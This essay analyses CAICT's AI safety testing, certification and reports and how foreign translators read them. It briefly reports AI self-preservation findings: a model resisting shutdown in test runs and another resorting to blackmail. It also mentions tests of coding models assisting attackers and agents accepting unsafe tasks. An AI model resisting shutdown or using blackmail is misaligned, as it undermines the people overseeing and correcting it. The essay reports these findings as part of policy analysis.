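In July 2025, CAICT's president led the release of an expanded version of the 2024 commitments under the China AI Safety and Development Association. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes the association as a consortium of existing institutions, including CAICT, that China presents as its equivalent of other countries' AI safety institutes. The new version added international cooperation and put slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek did not sign it. DeepSeek's reasons are not public, and not signing doesn't show that it had abandoned the earlier commitments.

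In February 2026, 13 companies signed a separate AIIA pledge on the safety of agents. Soon afterward, AIIA began testing the security of cloud platforms that run OpenClaw, an agent whose rapid spread in China had prompted several government warnings. The tests covered cloud providers but not every company that had signed the pledge.

There is little direct evidence of whether companies keep these promises. AI Frontiers found that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, but that is a different pledge, and Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign it at the summit.

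The best indirect evidence is on transparency and comes from a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, summarized in China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The study covered 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had published safety results that the researchers could match to a specific model, and nine of those had them by launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 of the releases.

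Seven of the nine developers, all but Moonshot and StepFun, had signed the 2024 commitments, if ByteDance is counted through its cloud company, Volcano Engine. But the 3.6% figure doesn't measure compliance, because it includes models released before the commitments, which don't explicitly require companies to publish test results. Companies may also have tested models privately, which would satisfy the promise to test. The figures do suggest that few companies have interpreted their promise of transparency broadly.

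CAICT is well placed to provide better evidence because it runs AIIA's secretariat and tests many of the signatories' models. In 2025 it planned to help implement the expanded pledge through disclosure and testing. It could easily start by publishing the names of the models in its quarterly tests.

### Mandatory registration

Chinese law requires companies to register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before they launch a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, and none of these tests replaces that registration. Companies don't need a CAICT certificate to launch a product, but they cannot legally launch a public chatbot that fails registration. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* counts more than 6,000 such filings, 67 of them from Alibaba.

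Most of the registration requirements concern what a model says. An applicant needs a safety assessment of more than 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms covering 31 categories of risk. Its model must also handle a large bank of sensitive questions without refusing too many ordinary ones. The rival MIIT benchmark also covers 31 risks, so its designers may have built it around registration. That would make it more immediately useful to companies than CAICT's broader benchmark.

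Registration has created a market for help with filings. A ChinaTalk reporter posed as a student founder and asked online vendors to prepare a filing for a generative AI product. The vendors quoted 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000), and one offered a refund if the application failed. Some local governments give registered companies subsidies or computing credits that can be worth far more than the fee, though many applicants don't qualify. Larger firms such as RealAI also offer more technical services, including attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

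Companies pay these prices for legal permission to launch, so the prices are a poor guide to the value of a voluntary certificate. CAICT's tests may be more useful for risks that registration largely leaves out. ChinaTalk found that the Cyberspace Administration's rules focus on political and social content and rarely deal with dangerous misuse or models that pursue the wrong goals. The coding tests covered a serious risk that a list of blocked words would do little to prevent.

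### What the certificates are worth

Sheehan saw two possible outcomes of the first facial-recognition certificates. Rigorous tests could speed up research into how AI systems reach their decisions, or certification could become bureaucratic rent-seeking, with institutions profiting from approvals that do little for safety.

The wider Chinese market gives some grounds for the second concern. 中华网's *AI-CMM首批企业颁证仪式在杭州举行，12家企业获人工智能应用能力成熟度评估证书* (2026) covers a ceremony where a Beijing evaluation centre gave 12 companies certificates for their ability to use AI. The centre had helped draft the association standards behind the certificates, and one of the companies organized the ceremony. The certificates may still be accurate, but a buyer has good reason to ask for other evidence.

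State bodies with stronger technical credentials are entering the market too. In September 2026 the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center awarded its first qualifications for AI security services to six companies, according to 财经网's *360首批获得国家级人工智能安全一级资质* (2026). One of them, the security company 360, already held the centre's qualifications in six other fields. 东方网's *中国电子技术标准化研究院赛西实验室首批人工智能防火墙测评* (2026), which mostly praises Huawei's product, reports that CESI's laboratory released its first test results for AI firewalls the same month. These certificates cover different things, so a customer can't easily compare them with each other or with CAICT's.

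Companies choose whether to apply for CAICT's certificates, so those that expect to fail can stay away. Those that pass announce it, but the public knows little about the tests they took. CAICT publishes more detailed results for some other tests, usually without naming the products that did badly. Anonymity probably helps CAICT persuade companies to take part, but it also removes much of the pressure on them to improve.

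The programme has still arguably built real expertise. MacroPolo expected the early tests to be crude and to improve with practice, and they seem to have improved. CAICT has gone from certifying facial recognition to measuring how often coding models assist attackers and how often agents accept unsafe tasks. Its staff also worked with two universities to disclose and fix a security flaw in OpenClaw. Ding compared three Chinese safety evaluations in 2025 and considered CAICT's the clear leader in regular updates, partly because AIIA brought in companies. CAICT also rated 11 of the 15 coding models as medium or high risk, a result it would have had little reason to publish if it were interested only in selling approvals.

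Chinese officials also see gaps in the present system. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre called for regular professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Spot checks would make voluntary certificates more credible, because a regulator could catch a product that became unsafe after passing a test. Li did not say who would carry out the third-party checks, and CAICT would be only one of several candidates.

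## How foreign translators and analysts read the reports

CAICT writes its reports in Chinese, mainly for Chinese companies and officials. Foreign readers mostly learn about them through a small group of translators and analysts, who decide which reports to cover and how much of each to pass on.

### What each reader does with a report

DigiChina often translated excerpts. In February 2019 it translated the definitions and policy recommendations from a CAICT white paper on AI *anquan* and omitted most of the text between them. In New America's 2018 profile, DigiChina described such papers as an account of how CAICT and MIIT saw new technologies, and as an effort by MIIT to claim a role while rival parts of the party-state were also setting standards. On that view, a white paper may show only that the ministry wants influence over a subject.

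Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translates whole documents and adds a short note on each. CSET (2023) listed seven of its translations of Chinese papers on the AI industry: three from CAICT, three from CESI and one from a private research firm. CSET said they gave insight into "Chinese expert views", which may differ from the government's. The list identifies CAICT as a think tank under MIIT, but the note above CAICT's *Artificial Intelligence White Paper (2022)* calls it only "a Chinese think tank". Readers can use a full translation to check a quotation in context, but they have to judge its importance themselves.

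Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translates reports for ChinAI and adds his own comments. He writes informally and tells readers when he hasn't finished a document.

Beijing-based Concordia AI divides most items in *AI Safety in China* into background, content and implications, so readers can easily tell the summary from Concordia's own judgement. In March 2024 Concordia and CAICT jointly asked companies for examples of good practice in managing frontier AI risks, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of Chinese bodies that do similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes. Concordia therefore knows CAICT better than most foreign readers do, but it is also less of an outsider.

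Matt Sheehan pays more attention to who issued a paper and which ministry backs it. In January 2022 he described three approaches to governing AI. The Cyberspace Administration wrote rules for online algorithms, CAICT built tests and certificates, and the science ministry promoted ethics principles and review boards. He saw the ministries as competing to get the central leadership to adopt their projects. He thought the Cyberspace Administration had a clear advantage but would probably need CAICT's tools to judge whether an algorithm was explainable.

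These readers also rely on each other's work. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* searched Concordia's publications and Sheehan's articles for institutions to include, and ranked CAICT among the most promising. Ding then cited that ranking in ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, where he also used Concordia's newsletter for background. Several English-language sources that agree CAICT is important may therefore not have reached that conclusion independently.

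### The November 2025 safety report

Concordia and Ding both covered the AI safety report that CAICT published on 24 November 2025, and they took very different things from it.

Concordia's AI Safety in China focused on how CAICT prioritized AI risks. It reported that CAICT gave high priority to severe and likely risks that current systems already show, though without specific examples. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries were a medium priority because they were likely but less severe. Loss of control was a medium-low priority, but CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for it.

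The medium-low priority ranking is easy to misquote because it combines very high severity with low near-term likelihood. An analyst would be wrong to cite the severity as proof of alarm in Beijing, or the ranking as proof of indifference.

Ding used the same report mainly as a record of tests. In March 2026 he covered the coding-model results in ChinAI and complained mildly that CAICT had kept most results anonymous. He also picked out a finding by Peking University researchers that a short prompt about the distance between two paths in a tree could make DeepSeek's R1 reason endlessly. His takeaways did not mention the ranking, which may have been in pages he hadn't reached, since he said he had read half of a 40-page PDF. Concordia gave the length as 58 pages, so the two may have used different versions.

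Concordia was also surprised that CAICT did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed their importance. But an omission from one CAICT report is weak evidence of what the government thinks, or even of what CAICT thinks. Three days after the report came out, the central government published a white paper on arms control that warned about AI and dual-use chemicals. In January 2026, CAICT mentioned biological and chemical weapons in its governance report, though only as an example of a risk whose probability companies would struggle to calculate.

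### The January 2026 governance report

Ding covered that governance report before the November one. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, he concluded that Chinese scholars and policymakers were "very plugged into" AI governance abroad. His evidence included citations of a German research centre's paper on jailbreaks, an international list of vulnerabilities in language models, and Stanford's AI Index.

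He was working from slides that summarized the report. The full text does not include the German paper or the list of vulnerabilities, but it still supports his conclusion. CAICT's January 2026 report covers American tests in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 runs, and others in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 84% of runs. It also surveys policy in the European Union, the United States, Britain and Singapore.

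Citing foreign work doesn't necessarily mean following it closely. Two links in the report's footnotes carry a tag that ChatGPT adds, so someone probably found those sources with the chatbot's help. Because the report relies heavily on foreign work, analysts could also mistake foreign findings for Chinese positions. Anyone who quoted the passage on blackmail as an official Chinese warning would be presenting an American finding as Chinese policy.

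### Documented misreadings

Ding's best-known mistake was to conclude that CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark was shrinking. In the summer of 2025 he wrote in *Abandoned?* that the published updates were covering less, because the first-quarter results dealt only with hallucinations, though he added that he might have missed something. He repeated the point in early 2026 when he covered the governance slides, in which he had so far found only the hallucination results. But the full text of that report also describes a test set of more than 15,000 items for coding models, and version 2.0 of the benchmark, which adds a frontier category. In March, after reading about the coding tests in the November report, Ding told readers that he had "wrongly determined" that the benchmark had shrunk.

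Ding may have conceded too much in his retraction. Even counting the coding tests, CAICT published results on fewer subjects in 2025 than in 2024. His only mistake was to infer from this that the programme itself was shrinking.

Databases can also mislabel the reports. Digital Policy Alert's *Published White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a tracker of digital regulation, correctly describes CAICT as a think tank and the 2021 paper as guidance, but its labels mark the paper as a "design requirement" that the central government "adopted" on 9 July 2021. The tracker's entry for an actual regulation, *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review*, has the same labels for the branch and level of government. A researcher who counted Chinese AI rules by these labels would include the white paper.

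### Safety, security and other translation problems

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", and English readers may not notice that the translator had to choose. In 2019 DigiChina mostly used "security" when translating a CAICT white paper. That suited the passages on using AI for network defence, censorship and monitoring public opinion, but it suited those on unemployment and unexplainable algorithms less well. Ding now writes "safety/security", which is clumsy but keeps both meanings.

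TC260 used "security" in its own English title for the *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a 2024 technical document. In a note, CSET explained that it chose "safety" because the text mainly dealt with accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse. Yet TC260 also told companies how their models should answer questions about China's political system and history, which few English speakers would call a safety matter.

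China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that this ambiguity has misled Western analysts. Its main example is Singer, who saw a surprising consensus between Chinese and Western developers in the 2024 company pledge that CAICT organised. Ten of the pledge's 17 signatories had also contributed to official safety standards whose list of risks starts with violations of "core socialist values". The China Media Project then asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, and two gave government talking points instead.

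This is a good objection to assuming that "safety" means the same thing in both countries. It is a weaker objection to Singer's comparison of the two pledges, which are similarly worded. The standards come from the Cyberspace Administration's system and the pledge from CAICT's alliance, and a company can censor its chatbot to meet the standards while also testing for cyberattacks under the pledge.

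Ding translated one test in the 2024 benchmark as "appeal for power", while *Chinese AISI Counterparts* has "appeals for rights". The difference matters because a model that seeks power is much more frightening than one that asks for rights. CAICT's graphic used the word for "rights" (权利), which sounds identical to the word for "power" (权力) and differs from it by one character. But the same graphic contained an obvious typing error between two other words that sound alike, so CAICT may have meant "power".

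The word "control" can also mislead, because in Chinese policy documents it sometimes means the state's control over AI development and sometimes human control over a machine. Context usually helps readers tell which is meant. In a 2023 report on large models, for example, CAICT cited researchers' warnings that AI could surpass human intelligence and dominate the Earth, so "control" there clearly means human control over AI.

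### What translators leave out

Translators' choices affect what foreigners think is important in China. CSET accepts requests for translations, and Ding lets his readers vote on what he translates. They voted overwhelmingly for the January governance report, although Ding had hoped they would choose an article about people who resist AI. Both methods favour subjects that already interest English-speaking readers.

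CAICT probably gains a further advantage by publishing long, free reports, since final standards can be harder to obtain. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* on generative AI standards includes a 2024 draft on training data that CSET translated in November 2025. China had issued the final version seven months earlier, but CSET had not found a public copy of the full text. Someone relying on translations could easily know more about what CAICT recommends than about what the standards require.

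### Checking Sheehan's indicator

In August 2021 Sheehan wrote in MacroPolo that CAICT "often represents" MIIT's position. Five months later he was more cautious, writing that CAICT was often seen that way but that the sign to watch was whether MIIT's leaders issued their own policy on trustworthy AI. He gave no deadline and did not define what would count as such a policy, so whether MIIT has issued one is open to argument.

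The ministry's 2024 standards guidelines covered many of the same topics without adopting the label. In July 2025 MIIT/TC1 published a guide to standards for AI safety governance in the ministry's industries. CAICT runs that committee's secretariat, so the guide is weak evidence of what the ministry's leaders think.

The best candidate came in April 2026. MIIT and nine other departments announced trial measures on ethics reviews for AI, which they had issued in March. According to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), reviewers must consider human well-being, fairness and justice, and "controllability and trustworthiness". China Electronics News lists three kinds of project that also need a second review by outside experts:

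- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications that can mobilize public opinion;
- highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk.

The experts have 30 days to respond, and the organisation must normally check an approved project at least every six months. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that in May MIIT started a pilot programme in selected provinces.

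This looks like the policy that Sheehan was waiting for, and Yao's *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (2026) presented it as a framework for trustworthy AI. But an expert quoted by Yao called the measures an extension of China's existing science and technology ethics system, and Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* traces them to science and technology ethics policies from 2022 and 2023. So they come mainly from the science ministry's approach, which Sheehan had described as the lightest of the three.

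MIIT may have the leading role because it took over a project that the science ministry no longer sponsored, rather than because CAICT succeeded. Sheehan noted in 2026 that the science ministry had given up some of its responsibilities in a 2023 reorganisation and had since played a smaller part in domestic regulation.

CAICT's approach appears in one chapter of the measures, which calls for standards, testing, certification and advice to help companies with ethics reviews. CAICT already provides most of these services. The indicator was partly met. MIIT now leads a binding policy that includes trustworthiness among its criteria, but it doesn't seem to have issued a policy devoted to trustworthy AI. Even if it had, that would not have shown that the white paper was the cause.

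### How far the reports can serve as signals

The best argument for reading CAICT's reports as signals is that some of the people involved also help make policy. CAICT staff help run the ministry's standards committee, and Ding noted that the governance slides had four authors, affiliated with CAICT, its industry alliance, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security. Officials who help write a report presumably know what their colleagues would find acceptable, though their involvement does not commit their ministries to it.

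The reports are also a fairly good guide to what CAICT itself will do. In the white paper that DigiChina translated in 2019, CAICT recommended a public platform for testing and certifying AI, with shared test samples and a pool of expert assessors. CAICT had begun testing AI systems in 2018 and later built a large testing programme, so the recommendation was partly an announcement of its own plans.

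The reports are a much worse guide to the Chinese government as a whole, because CAICT's ministry is not the main AI regulator. Sheehan recommends that American officials approach the Cyberspace Administration for talks on mandatory testing. He also warns that the Chinese organisations best placed to talk to Americans often have little power, which is a reason not to judge CAICT's importance by how often foreigners hear from it.

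Other parts of the state can also have different priorities from CAICT's. In September 2026, less than a year after CAICT had ranked the risk of loss of control medium-low, TC260 made preventing it part of one of the five principles in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*. The two documents can be consistent, since TC260 was stating a general principle and CAICT was ranking near-term work, but an analyst who had read only CAICT would have underestimated how prominent the subject was in official documents.

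A reasonable rule is to claim more only as more official bodies commit themselves:

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A CAICT report alone | CAICT considers the subject important and may soon run tests on it | Whether MIIT or any other agency agrees |
| A report and a formal standards project on the same subject | The standards authorities have accepted the subject as worth a standard | Whether the report led to the project, and what the final text will require |
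| A document issued by MIIT | The ministry's official position, which is binding if the document is a regulation | Whether CAICT influenced it, how MIIT will enforce it, and what agencies that did not sign it think |

By this rule, the medium-low ranking for loss of control is CAICT's opinion and should be quoted as such. MIIT has, however, approved the sector standard on managing AI risk inside companies, which CAICT led.
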